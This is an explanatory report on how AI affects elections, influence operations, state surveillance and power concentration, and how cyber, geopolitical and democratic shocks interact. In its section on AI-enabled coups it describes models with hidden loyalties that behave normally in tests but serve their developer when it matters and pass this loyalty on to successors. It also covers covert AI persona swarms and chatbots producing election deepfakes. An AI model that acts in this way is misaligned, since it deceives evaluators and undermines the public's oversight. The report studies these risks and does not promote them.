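Later reviews found plenty of AI content but little sign that it had decided elections. Britain's Alan Turing Institute found no conclusive evidence that AI content changed the result of the American election, though it helped spread false claims. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 political uses of AI and found that half were not deceptive,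 such as candidates using it to translate their speeches. Much of the deceptive content would have been cheap to make without AI.

The forecasters correctly predicted that fakes would become easier to make, but they overestimated how much a shortage of fakes had limited misinformation. A misleading caption on a real photograph is often enough to deceive people, especially those who already want to believe it.

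The reviews have limits too. Fact-checkers see little of what people share in private messages, and a lack of evidence that AI changed a result does not prove that it changed no votes. AI content was also fairly common in some places. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) cites a study that found about 12% of the images in posts about the US presidential race on the social network X were AI-generated.

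### The American midterms of 2026

AI became a normal campaign tool in the two years before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Gueorguieva and colleagues searched the websites, emails and X posts of 12,977 candidates from 2023 to 2025 and found a significant rise in text and images that detection software identified as AI-made. Challengers used more AI content than incumbents, and campaigns often didn't disclose it. About half of US states restrict deceptive AI content in elections or require candidates to label it, but these laws seem to have had little effect on how much AI content candidates produced.

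The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, began counting AI-made advertisements in 2026. Its first count, in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), found at least $19.7 million in spending on them by late May. The project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) put the total at just under $80 million for at least 164 advertisements by 4 September. Of these advertisements, 80% came from Republican candidates and groups supporting them, and 69% carried no notice that they used AI. By mid-October the project had counted more than 200 advertisements and more than $137 million in spending (Chris Walker, *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Midterm Ads*, 2026).

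The true totals are higher, because trackers can't always tell when an advertiser has used AI. Even so, $137 million is little more than 1% of the $10 billion or more that campaigns and outside groups spent on advertising, according to Dale Leal's *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026). The tracker's figures also mostly reflect the cost of showing the advertisements, which AI does not reduce.

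AI can blur the line between quotation and invention. In one of the best-known examples, Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the US Senate in Texas, released a video in which an AI-made version of his opponent, James Talarico, appeared to rewrite the Book of Genesis. The words came from real remarks, but the advertisement altered some of them and removed their context. A notice that the video used AI appeared after 20 seconds.

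By early December, researchers did not appear to have published an estimate of how such advertisements affected the results. An estimate will be difficult to make because campaigns advertise most heavily in close races, so simply comparing places with many AI advertisements to places with few would be misleading. In an experiment published three weeks after the vote, Velez and colleagues found that only about 0.7% of conversations on their platform in August and September concerned the midterms.

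Voters who did ask chatbots about election fraud would mostly have received sensible answers. Between February and August, the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, gave six chatbots false claims about rigged machines and illegal voting. All six refused to endorse the claims, though they made some factual errors, according to Ahmed (2026), one of the researchers, in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*.

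The results for images, video and audio were much worse. Every tool the Brennan Center tested produced convincing fakes, including a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box and a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. When the researchers asked chatbots whether these fakes were authentic, most answered wrongly, even about images they had made themselves. In October the researchers repeated the requests for fake images. ChatGPT now produced only cartoons, but Google's Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI created a fake presidential order that it had refused to make in April. The tests did not measure how many such fakes voters saw.

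### Influence operations

An influence operation is an organised and usually concealed effort to shape the opinions or behaviour of a public. In October 2026 OpenAI said that it had stopped an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write their articles. Ahmed reports that the operators placed almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Using real publications meant that the operators did not have to build their own audience. Nobody has shown how many people read the stories or changed their minds because of them.

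Morgan Wack and colleagues (2025) studied a Russian-linked website that posed as an American news outlet. After the site started using AI, it published more articles on a wider range of topics, and readers in an experiment found them about as persuasive as the earlier ones. The study did not measure the effect on public opinion.

Influence operations can produce many posts with little effect, as an older Russian campaign shows. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) compared what about 1,500 Americans saw on Twitter in 2016 with changes in their political views. They found no meaningful link between seeing posts from Russia's Internet Research Agency and changes in attitudes or voting. One percent of users accounted for 70% of exposure to the posts, and most of those heavily exposed were already strong Republicans.

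An influence operation can also do harm through the reaction to it. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence agencies described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the surprise winner, Călin Georgescu. The annulment voided every vote cast in that round, although no one has established how many votes the campaign changed or how much it relied on AI.

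Some influence operations now target chatbots instead of people. A pro-Russian network called Pravda published millions of articles in 2024, although its websites had few human visitors. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of its tests. Academic researchers later tested four chatbots and found false claims in only 5% of the answers. They concluded that chatbots cite such sites mainly when a question is so obscure that few better sources exist. The results are compatible because NewsGuard chose questions about claims that the network had promoted. Velez and colleagues think biased sources could have larger effects than hidden instructions, although their own experiment did not test such sources.

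The most serious warning came from Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues, who described "swarms" of AI agents that act as people in *Science* in January 2026. Each agent has a persona with its own history and memory. They could join an online community, adapt to its members and coordinate their posts to make a view held by almost nobody appear widely shared. Repeated text often exposed older networks of fake accounts, but AI personas can express one idea in thousands of ways.

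This is a forecast of what such swarms could do, not a measurement of their effects. The closest evidence comes from University of Zurich researchers, who secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in a debating forum on Reddit in 2024 and 2025. Some of the accounts had invented personal histories, and one posed as a trauma counsellor. In an early draft, the researchers reported that the comments changed people's minds several times as often as human ones, but they decided not to publish after an outcry over the deception. Even if the result was right, it may not apply elsewhere, because people visit that forum to have their opinions challenged. The experiment is better evidence that AI personas can go unnoticed for months than that they can change an election.

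### How fakes let people dismiss true evidence

In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a large crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was made with AI, although thousands of people had been there. Scholars call the benefit of dismissing real evidence as fake the "liar's dividend". Josephine Walker (2026) reports in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that Nate Persily of Stanford University considers such dismissals a greater danger than voters believing fakes.

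The logic does not require voters to be foolish. Suppose a video shows a minister taking a bribe. If the minister is guilty, there is a 50% chance that a genuine video will emerge. If the minister is innocent, there is a chance *f* that someone will produce a convincing fake. A viewer who thought beforehand that the minister was guilty with probability *p* should now believe it with probability:

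0.5p / (0.5p + f(1 − p))

| Viewer's belief in the minister's guilt before the video | After the video, if fakes are rare (f = 1%) | After the video, if fakes are common (f = 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 67% |
| 10% | 85% | 18% |

When fakes are rare, a video that appears to show a minister's wrongdoing convinces nearly everyone, including the minister's supporters. When fakes are common, the video still influences neutral viewers but leaves most supporters unconvinced, even if it is genuine. The two groups could once agree on what had happened but now disagree more, though both have reasoned correctly. This doubt also protects innocent ministers, so it is not always harmful.

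In five experiments, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno (2024) presented reports of real political scandals to more than 15,000 American adults. When a politician falsely dismissed the story as misinformation, the politician's support rose among participants who had read about the scandal, but not among those who had watched a video of it. The experiments took place before realistic AI video became widely available, so video may now offer less protection against false denials.

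Doubt about evidence can spread even when nobody is lying. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick (2020) showed about 2,000 British adults versions of a fake video of Barack Obama. More people were unsure about it than fooled by it, and those who were unsure trusted news on social media less. General warnings can have a similar effect. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow (2022) found that telling people about deepfakes made them more likely to disbelieve genuine political videos but no better at spotting fake ones. Chatbots that can't recognise images they generated are unlikely to settle whether a video is real, so viewers have to judge it largely by who recorded it and who has checked it.

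## How AI could reduce rulers' dependence on the public

A ruler who has lost the public's support can still give orders, but other people have to carry them out. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against East Germany's communist government. Thousands of armed police and soldiers stood ready, but local commanders let the march go ahead, and nine days later the country's leader, Erich Honecker, resigned. The ability of officials and soldiers to refuse orders limits what rulers can do in democracies as well as dictatorships. AI could weaken this limit by letting a government do more with fewer people.

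### Whose cooperation a government needs

| Group | What it can refuse to do | How AI could make refusal matter less |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers and police | Fire on crowds or arrest opponents | Armed drones and robots follow orders, and surveillance finds organisers before a crowd forms |
| Officials | Carry out unlawful instructions or keep them secret | Software decides who gets a permit, a pension or a visit from the police |
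| Workers | Keep the economy running | AI systems and robots replace strikers |
| Taxpayers | Pay without a say in how the government spends the money | A few AI companies supply most of the revenue |

Some of these changes are closer than others. Many governments already use AI surveillance, but no army could yet hold a hostile city with machines alone, and no state gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies. Governments have already automated some administration, even without AI. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, replaced manual checks with an automatic calculation and wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. Front-line staff warned that the debts were wrong, but the government still sent the letters without their agreement.

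The fewer people a plan needs, the more likely it is that all of them will go along. Suppose a plan to ignore an election result needs 100 officers, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing. The chance that none refuses is about 0.6% (0.95 to the hundredth power). If AI reduces the number of officers needed to five, the chance rises to about 77%. Real officers watch one another, so refusal can spread, but so can the belief that the plot has already succeeded.

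### Surveillance and unrest in China

The best evidence that AI strengthens a government's control comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). It combines news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020 with local police and security agencies' contracts with facial-recognition companies, drawn from about three million government contracts. When unrest in a prefecture, a unit of local government, rose by one standard deviation, purchases of facial-recognition AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

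The researchers used the weather to test whether the AI worked, because unrest leads to purchases of AI and a simple comparison of places with more and less of it would be misleading. Certain combinations of rain, thunder and other conditions make protests more or less likely on days when there is unrest elsewhere in China. In prefectures whose police had a stock of AI one standard deviation larger, weather that favoured unrest had about a quarter less effect. Where the police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the weather's effect fell by about half.

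AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools made no clear difference, which suggests the result reflects policing and not just richer or better-run local government. Police forces also hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. These hiring changes are the most direct sign that AI can reduce a government's need for people, although they do not show that the remaining officers became less able to refuse orders.

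Unlike the weather, the stock of AI was under the government's control, so prefectures that bought more may have differed in other ways. The simplest version of the estimate is also only weakly statistically significant. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Their data end before governments could use modern language models to read and summarise what millions of people write.

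Police contracts helped the industry grow too. Two years after winning their first police contract in a place with recent unrest, companies had produced about 49% more software, including products for commercial customers. They were also about three times as likely to start exporting.

### What happens when governments import it

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) traced 1,636 surveillance AI deals between 2008 and 2021. China made 250 of these sales and the United States 215. Compared with its other high-technology exports, China's surveillance AI was about 22 percentage points more likely to go to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies. American exports showed no such pattern. Autocracies and weak democracies, but not mature democracies, were also more likely to buy from China in years of unrest.

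Of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that bought the most Chinese AI during unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. The difference is four countries, and a government that buys surveillance equipment may also be tightening its control in other ways. Beraja and colleagues therefore treat the purchases and the decline of institutions as possible results of the same policy.

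Sales by the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei suggest that a country's institutions affect how it uses such technology. Huawei agreed to 153 projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. In autocracies, internet filtering, shutdowns and social media monitoring then rose above the level predicted from trends in countries without such projects. The increase was about 20–25% of the average gap between autocracies and democracies in expert ratings of these practices. Democracies showed no consistent change. Much of the equipment was ordinary network hardware, so these results are better evidence about digital technology in general than about AI.

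A survey by the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, found that 11 African governments had spent at least $2 billion on surveillance systems such as facial recognition and number-plate tracking, according to Inter Press Service's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa to Spy* (2026). Nigeria alone had spent more than $470 million. The researchers found no compelling evidence that the systems had reduced terrorism or serious crime. In Mozambique, they found cameras in places where support for the opposition was concentrated. China also sells tools for controlling the internet. Vanderbilt Institute of National Security's *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (2026) analyses leaked documents from Geedge Networks, which makes a commercial version of China's own censorship system.

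### Seizing power with a small group

Surveillance helps a government that already has police to act on what it learns. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider a more extreme possibility in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Their argument starts from the fact that people who seize power have always needed many helpers. If AI can eventually do the helpers' work, and a few people control the most capable AI, those few could take over a country with little human support. The report describes three ways this could happen:

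- **Loyalty to one person.** A head of government orders military AI systems to obey that person, even against the law.
- **Hidden loyalty.** A developer trains a model to behave normally in tests but to serve the developer when it matters. If the model helps to build its successors, it may pass the loyalty on.
- **Exclusive access.** A small group gets AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

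*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) gives an example in which only an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted use of their company's next model. Without outside oversight, they could start using it to gain power before the public knew what it could do.

Armed forces often take a decade or more to replace major equipment, and most of their work still needs people, which is one reason to doubt that AI will make rulers less dependent on soldiers. But plotters would not have to automate a whole army. In South Korea in 2024, they might have been able to prevent the vote against martial law by surrounding the National Assembly with a few hundred machines they controlled.

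Plotters would also face courts, regional governments, other military units and foreign states, some with powerful AI of their own. Rival developers have often been only months apart, so exclusive access to the most advanced AI may not last long. It would last longer if AI sped up the leading developer's research enough to widen its lead.

AI also creates a new kind of dependence. Data centres need electricity, technicians and replacement chips, many of them imported. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) points out that AI increases what a state can do but makes its rulers rely on the companies that provide it. This dependence restrains a ruler who must govern for years, but much less one who needs AI for only a night, as in a coup. It also moves the power to refuse orders from thousands of soldiers to a few companies, which a ruler could threaten or recruit.

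Citizens and watchdogs can also use AI, for example to search government contracts for corruption or to challenge an unlawful decision in court. But a journalist who uncovers a crime still needs a court, a parliament or voters to act on it, whereas a government can itself arrest the people its software identifies. AI therefore helps watchdogs most where courts, parliaments and elections still work.

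These objections make a coup with almost no human support unlikely in the near future. But most of them hold only while armies consist largely of people and several groups control AI. Governments can change both conditions through the systems they buy.

### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control even if nobody plans to take it from them. They start from the claim that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because neither can function without people's labour. In the United States, for instance, workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

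If AI does most jobs better and more cheaply than people, companies that keep people in charge will lose business to those that don't. As wages shrink, workers have less power to strike and consumers have less power to choose what to buy. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. The companies that gain can use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the process harder to reverse. People might still live comfortably but have little say, or they might eventually be unable to afford land and energy that AI systems can use more profitably.

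Oil states offer a partial test of the claim about taxes, because they too can pay for government without taxing most of their citizens' work. Michael Ross (2001) found that oil-rich countries tend to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found no general sign that oil had made them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one. The source of a state's money probably matters less where strong institutions already exist.

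Pensioners are another counterexample. Most no longer work, yet they have great influence in many democracies because they vote. However, their votes count only as long as officials and soldiers respect election results, so voting can't fully replace the power to refuse.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Voters who saw their jobs disappearing could tax or restrict AI long before they became powerless. Kulveit and colleagues expect such action to be difficult because of competition between companies and the political influence of those that gain, but they don't show that it would fail. Their account of these pressures is more convincing than their conclusion that the loss of control could become permanent and even lead to human extinction.

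### When public institutions receive too much

Citizens also influence governments through complaints, appeals, lawsuits and comments on proposed rules. The effort of writing these used to keep their number manageable. AI removes most of that effort, so an agency may receive far more than it can read, even if every submission is polite, relevant and lawful. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues) calls this "congested bureaucracy".

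Suppose an office can handle 1,000 appeals a week and receives 900. If AI raises the number it receives to 1,200 and the office works no faster, the backlog grows by 200 a week. After a year it reaches 10,400, and a new appeal has to wait more than ten weeks.

Activists have caused this kind of overload without AI. After the 2020 American election, they sent so many requests for public records that Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff away from running elections. In a small test in 2019, Max Weiss, a Harvard student, showed how easily AI could add to the volume. He used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's health insurance for people on low incomes. They made up more than half of all the comments, and people who tried to tell them from human ones did no better than chance. Weiss then withdrew them. The test measured how many comments got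 through, not how much delay they caused, and good measurements of AI's effect on delays are still lacking.

Filtering out AI-written text would be a poor remedy because detectors make mistakes and a person who writes badly may need AI to make a valid appeal. Fees and complicated forms reduce the number of submissions, but mostly by discouraging people with less money or time. Agencies can use AI to sort and summarise what they receive, but a biased system could keep some people's complaints from reaching an official.

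The remedy should depend on what the institution needs to know. An appeals office has to consider every case, so it needs more capacity and a way to combine duplicates. A consultation is meant to find out what the public thinks, and a large volume of comments was never a reliable measure of that. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest randomly selected panels of citizens, which outsiders can't flood because the organisers choose who takes part. They also suggest online platforms where people vote on short statements, but these still need to check that each participant is a real person.

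### Safeguards for government and military AI

Davidson and colleagues want AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, including the heads of the government or company that controls them. They also want outside experts to test models for hidden loyalties. Such tests are useful but can't prove that a model has none, because a developer who hides a loyalty will try to make it appear only in situations that testers don't anticipate.

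A rule that military AI must act lawfully would do little to restrain a government that can change the law, as Viktor Orbán's did in Hungary. In February 2026 the US Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to let it use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. A company's refusal can prevent abuse, but it lets unelected executives set limits for an elected government. Legislatures can avoid this by writing specific limits into law.

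Audit logs record who gave each instruction and what the AI did. They are most useful against slow abuse, such as a police force that repeatedly searches for the same opposition politicians, and much less useful against a coup completed overnight. An auditor outside the agency must hold a copy that the agency cannot change and have the power to act on it.

Divided control is meant to stop an abuse while it is happening. Suppose a parliamentary committee, a court and the army's general staff can each suspend a city's armed police drones. A plotter would have to stop all three from doing so. But if their orders all pass through one company's servers, a single administrator there can block them. According to *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, divided control is therefore useful only if no single coalition can cut off every way of regaining control. Buying AI from several suppliers helps, as long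 as they don't all depend on the same data centre.

These controls have military drawbacks, because an enemy might trigger the shutdown and extra approvals take time. Delay could be disastrous in missile defence, which may have only minutes to respond. Delay does much less harm when the target is a crowd of the country's own citizens, so a government could require several approvals in such cases without weakening its defence against attack.

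## How cyber, geopolitical and democratic shocks feed one another

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, someone broke into hundreds of American government computers, many of them military. Officials suspected Iraq, but within weeks investigators traced the intrusion to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had coached them. The timing had made a fairly minor break-in look like preparation for war.

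| Link | How it works | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber to geopolitical | Officials mistake an intrusion for preparation for war | United States, 1998 |
| Cyber to democratic | Hackers steal a party's documents and release them during a campaign | United States, 2016 |
| Geopolitical to cyber | An army disables networks that other countries also use | Viasat, 2022 |
| Geopolitical to democratic | A government uses a foreign war to justify ruling by decree | Hungary, 2022 |
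| Democratic to cyber | A government hacks its opponents' phones | Poland, 2019 |
| Democratic to geopolitical | A leader provokes a rival to create an emergency at home | South Korea, 2024 (alleged) |

### Stolen emails and a late warning

In the spring of 2016 Russian military intelligence broke into the computers of the US Democratic National Committee and the email account of John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. WikiLeaks published about 20,000 of the committee's emails on 22 July, three days before the party's convention. They showed staff favouring Clinton over Bernie Sanders, and the committee's chair resigned. Podesta's emails followed in instalments from 7 October. The documents were largely genuine, so fact-checkers could do little about them. Donald Trump won the election by about 78,000 votes across three states, but nobody has managed to separate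 the effect of the emails from everything else in the campaign.

Polarisation slowed the official response. President Barack Obama's advisers feared a public warning would look like an attempt to help Clinton, so they asked leaders of both parties for a joint statement. By their account, the Republican leader in the Senate resisted a strong one. The government did not name Russia until 7 October. On 31 October it warned Moscow through a channel the two countries had built to reduce nuclear risks and later extended to cyber incidents.

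A government can use the same method against its own opponents. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that someone had hacked the phone of Krzysztof Brejza 33 times in 2019 with Pegasus, spyware that its maker sells only to governments. Brejza was running the Polish opposition's election campaign, and state television broadcast doctored messages from his phone.

Polarisation can delay warnings, and it can also lead people to ignore them. Elisa Long, Keith Chen and Ryne Rohla (2020) used smartphone location data to study evacuations during Hurricane Irma, which struck Florida in 2017 after conservative commentators had dismissed hurricane warnings as exaggerated. About 34% of likely Trump voters evacuated, compared with 45% of likely Clinton voters. There had been no such gap in earlier hurricanes. Similar distrust could lead people to ignore a warning that their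 water is contaminated or that a video is fake.

### War as a reason for emergency powers

In May 2022 Hungary's parliament changed the constitution to let the government declare an emergency because of a war in a neighbouring country. Viktor Orbán declared one the same day, citing the war in Ukraine, and gained the power to rule by decree. One of the first decrees imposed special taxes on banks and energy companies. Parliament extended the emergency repeatedly, although no one had attacked Hungary.

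South Korea's President Yoon Suk Yeol invoked cyber, geopolitical and democratic threats together to defend his declaration of martial law in December 2024. He cited North Korean hacking and weak security at the election commission, where troops had arrived on the night of the declaration. The intelligence service had found weaknesses in the commission's systems in 2023, but no sign that anyone had altered votes. In November 2025, prosecutors charged Yoon with sending drones over Pyongyang to provoke a confrontation that would justify martial law. He denied the charge.

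Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney (2021) compared 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode during a state of emergency. Some of these emergencies may be a symptom of erosion rather than its cause, because leaders who already want more power have a reason to declare them.

Conflict also gives governments a reason to restrict information. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a doctored video seemed to show Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two jets. People viewed it hundreds of thousands of times, and some Indian news outlets reported it as real. Several Indian television channels also falsely reported an attack on Karachi's port. Stories like these can make it harder for leaders to stop fighting, though no one has shown that they changed a military decision in this case. The social network X said India had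 ordered it to block more than 8,000 accounts, including those of international news organisations. The order was meant to limit false reports, but it also cut off sources that people could have used to check them.

### Romania's annulled election

Romania's 2024 presidential election shows how alleged interference and the response to it can both reduce trust. Călin Georgescu, an independent nationalist, had averaged about 5% in the polls, according to OSW's *Romania constitutional court annuls presidential election* (2024). He came first in the first round on 24 November with 22.94% of the vote and was due to face Elena Lasconi, a centre-right candidate, in a runoff on 8 December.

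On 28 November Romania's national defence council said it had documents indicating cyberattacks by states and others. It also said that TikTok had given one candidate preferential treatment. PISM (2024), a Polish research institute, reported about 85,000 attacks on election systems on voting day, none of them successful. Such counts can include automated probes, so the total is a poor measure of how serious the attacks were. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December.

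The evidence of manipulation mostly concerned the campaign, not the vote count. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) describes three methods. Coordinated accounts produced fake engagement, which made TikTok recommend searches that helped Georgescu. Paid influencers praised an unnamed ideal candidate without disclosing the payment. Other users sent paid gifts during livestreams to spread political content. Georgescu declared zero campaign spending. The Romanian news site Snoop later reported that the tax authority had traced the money for one influencer campaign to the National Liberal Party, a rival of Georgescu's. The party denied that it had meant to help him.

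President Klaus Iohannis declassified the intelligence notes on 4 December, and Verfassungsblog (2024) reports that they mentioned interference by a foreign state. On 6 December the Constitutional Court unanimously annulled the whole election on its own initiative, while Romanians abroad were already voting in the second round, as International IDEA's *Romania* (2024) notes. The court's main reasons were that one candidate had gained an unfair advantage through hidden uses of digital technology and AI, that campaign material lacked the required labels, and that the campaign's funding was undeclared.

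Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the third-placed candidate. If the voters won over by the online campaign would otherwise have stayed at home, the campaign had to supply about one in six of his votes to change who reached the second round. That is plausible for a candidate who had polled at 5%, but no one has established that it happened.

In March 2025 the election authorities barred Georgescu from the rerun, and the Constitutional Court upheld the ban. George Simion, leader of the nationalist Alliance for the Union of Romanians (AUR), won 41% in the first round on 4 May, more than the 37% he and Georgescu had together won in November. Nicușor Dan, the pro-European mayor of Bucharest, won the second round two weeks later with 53.6%. Simion asked the court to annul this result too, again citing foreign interference, but the court refused.

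### Did the remedy harm democracy?

Lasconi, who might have won the cancelled vote, said the court was "trampling on democracy". The case for annulment is that campaign rules mean little if a candidate can break them and keep the benefit. The Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, accepts this for gross violations, but its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) treats annulment as a last resort. The irregularities must be serious enough that they may have affected the result, and the court must specify the violations and the evidence. Secret intelligence can provide context but cannot be the only basis for annulment. The commission also doubted that the content of a candidate's messages could justify annulment, but accepted that hidden funding could.

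The commission declined to judge the Romanian decision, yet both sides have used its report. The Constitutional Court's president claimed the commission's support in Romania Insider's *Head of Romanian Constitutional Court explains decision to annul 2024 presidential elections* (2026). *Venice Commission*, by the Romanian human-rights group APADOR-CH, argues that the annulment violated several of the report's standards. The European Court of Human Rights did not settle the matter either. Its *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025) rejected the complaint because the right to free elections that it enforces covers legislatures and does not normally extend to presidents.

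The court's finding on campaign money is convincing, because a campaign of that size almost certainly cost money. The annulment is harder to defend, because the public evidence was thin, the court reversed its own decision within four days, and it did not show how the violations had affected the result. Enforcing the rules on labels and funding before the vote would have done less damage.

Later events have not repaired trust. Two years after the annulment, Romania still had no official report on it, according to Digi24's *Doi ani de la anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024 și niciun raport* (2026). On 27 November 2026 Dan, now president, said that the annulment had not rested directly on Russian interference. Hours later he clarified that this was true only in the strict legal sense and that Russia had tried to manipulate the vote, as Agerpres' *Nicușor Dan* (2026) reports. Elbers's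 *2024* (2026) says that Dan's office may include the promised account in a broader review of Russian influence. Dumitrescu's *Romania’s High Court clears trial of far-right ex-candidate Georgescu* (2026) reports that Romania's highest court has allowed the trial of Georgescu and 21 others for alleged actions against the constitutional order.

The dispute also strained the alliance between the US and Europe. Officials in Brussels defended the annulment, but US Vice President JD Vance criticised it, as did the Kremlin. An operation meant to weaken Romania's ties with the West could therefore partly succeed even after the candidate it supported had lost.

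### Outages that look like attacks

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The update crashed fewer than 1% of Windows computers, but many of these belonged to organisations that people depend on. CrowdStrike could say within hours that no one had attacked it, which limited the political effects.

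The cause was less clear to the public when a series of systems failed in the United States in November 2026. On 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights nationwide. Officials said that work to replace old copper wires had flooded the network with data and overwhelmed an older system. Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency also had failures within days of the stoppage. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that these were separate outages linked to maintenance and technical changes. Arun Sundararajan of New York University found this plausible because people have become better at finding flaws much faster than at fixing them. Vasant Dhar, also at New York University, objected that nobody had fully explained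 the failures.

People had some reason to suspect an attack, since AI-driven intrusions were rising. The Agriculture Department reported a cybersecurity incident in the same period, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). The timing was lucky, because President Trump was about to meet China's leader on friendly terms. During a stand-off over Taiwan, the same week of failures could have put Trump under pressure to respond before engineers had found the causes.

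### When shocks share a cause

A common cause is a single event or shared dependency that makes several systems fail together. Suppose a major cyberattack, an international crisis and a serious attack on democratic institutions each have a 10% chance of happening in any year. If they are independent, the chance of all three happening in the same year is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that a shared factor causes all three shocks in 5% of years, while the overall chance of each stays at 10% a year. Each shock must then have a chance of about 5.3% (0.05 / 0.95) in the other 95% of years.

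| Number of shocks in a year | Independent shocks | Shared cause in 5% of years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9% | 80.8% |
| One | 24.3% | 13.5% |
| Two | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Three | 0.1% | 5.0% |

The share of years with at least one shock falls from 27% to 19%, but the share with all three rises from one in a thousand to one in twenty. A government that plans for each danger separately would see no difference, because each still has a 10% chance a year.

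The difference matters if shocks do more harm together than separately, for example because responding to each requires the same technicians and the same leaders' attention. Suppose one shock does 1 unit of harm, two at once do 4, and three do 9. The expected harm is 0.36 units a year if the shocks are independent and 0.62 with the shared cause. If the harms just added up, it would be 0.3 in both cases.

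Planners should therefore test whether their emergency staff, communications and backups could cope with all three shocks at once. They should also look for the shared cause, because removing it would cut the chance of each shock from 10% to about 5.3% and make a triple shock extremely rare. Past experience may not reveal the problem, because even with the shared cause, a country has about a 36% chance of going 20 years without a triple shock.

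### Relying on a few cloud and AI providers

In 2025 Amazon, Microsoft and Google received more than 60% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure, the rented computing that runs many organisations' software. On 20 October that year, a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted banks, the British tax authority's website and Signal, a messaging app that many officials use. A similar outage during a crisis between states could cut people off from their money, the news and their government at once. The rival states might blame each other for it, and a government might use the disorder to postpone an election.

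AI providers add a less visible dependency. If intelligence analysts, network defenders and journalists all use the same model, one error or hidden manipulation could mislead them all at once while every system seemed to be working. Using several companies' models helps less than one might expect. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of tests, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors.

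Concentration also has benefits. A large provider usually has better security than a hospital or a small ministry, and foreign cloud companies helped Ukraine keep its data safe. Like the shared cause in the example, moving to such a provider may reduce the total number of failures but make more of them happen at the same time. So far, provider failures have mainly caused economic disruption. No known case has set off a cyber emergency, an international crisis and an attack on democracy together.

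### How good is the research?

Researchers sometimes call a set of crises that worsen one another a "polycrisis". Michael Lawrence, Thomas Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024) distinguish crises that share an underlying stress, crises that trigger others like dominoes, and crises that reinforce each other. These categories help planners look for connections, but they do not show how often or how strongly crises connect.

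Evidence that one kind of shock can cause another is uneven, but it is better than the evidence for longer chains, in which a cyberattack causes a crisis that then weakens democracy. The evidence for those chains is mostly hypothetical. For single links, the studies of evacuation and emergency powers compare many people or countries, while the evidence that hackers could accidentally start a war consists mostly of near misses and war games. Case studies also exaggerate the links, because researchers write about the intrusions that alarm governments and leave out the thousands that don't. Most of the cyber incidents researchers have counted between rival states did not lead to a wider conflict.

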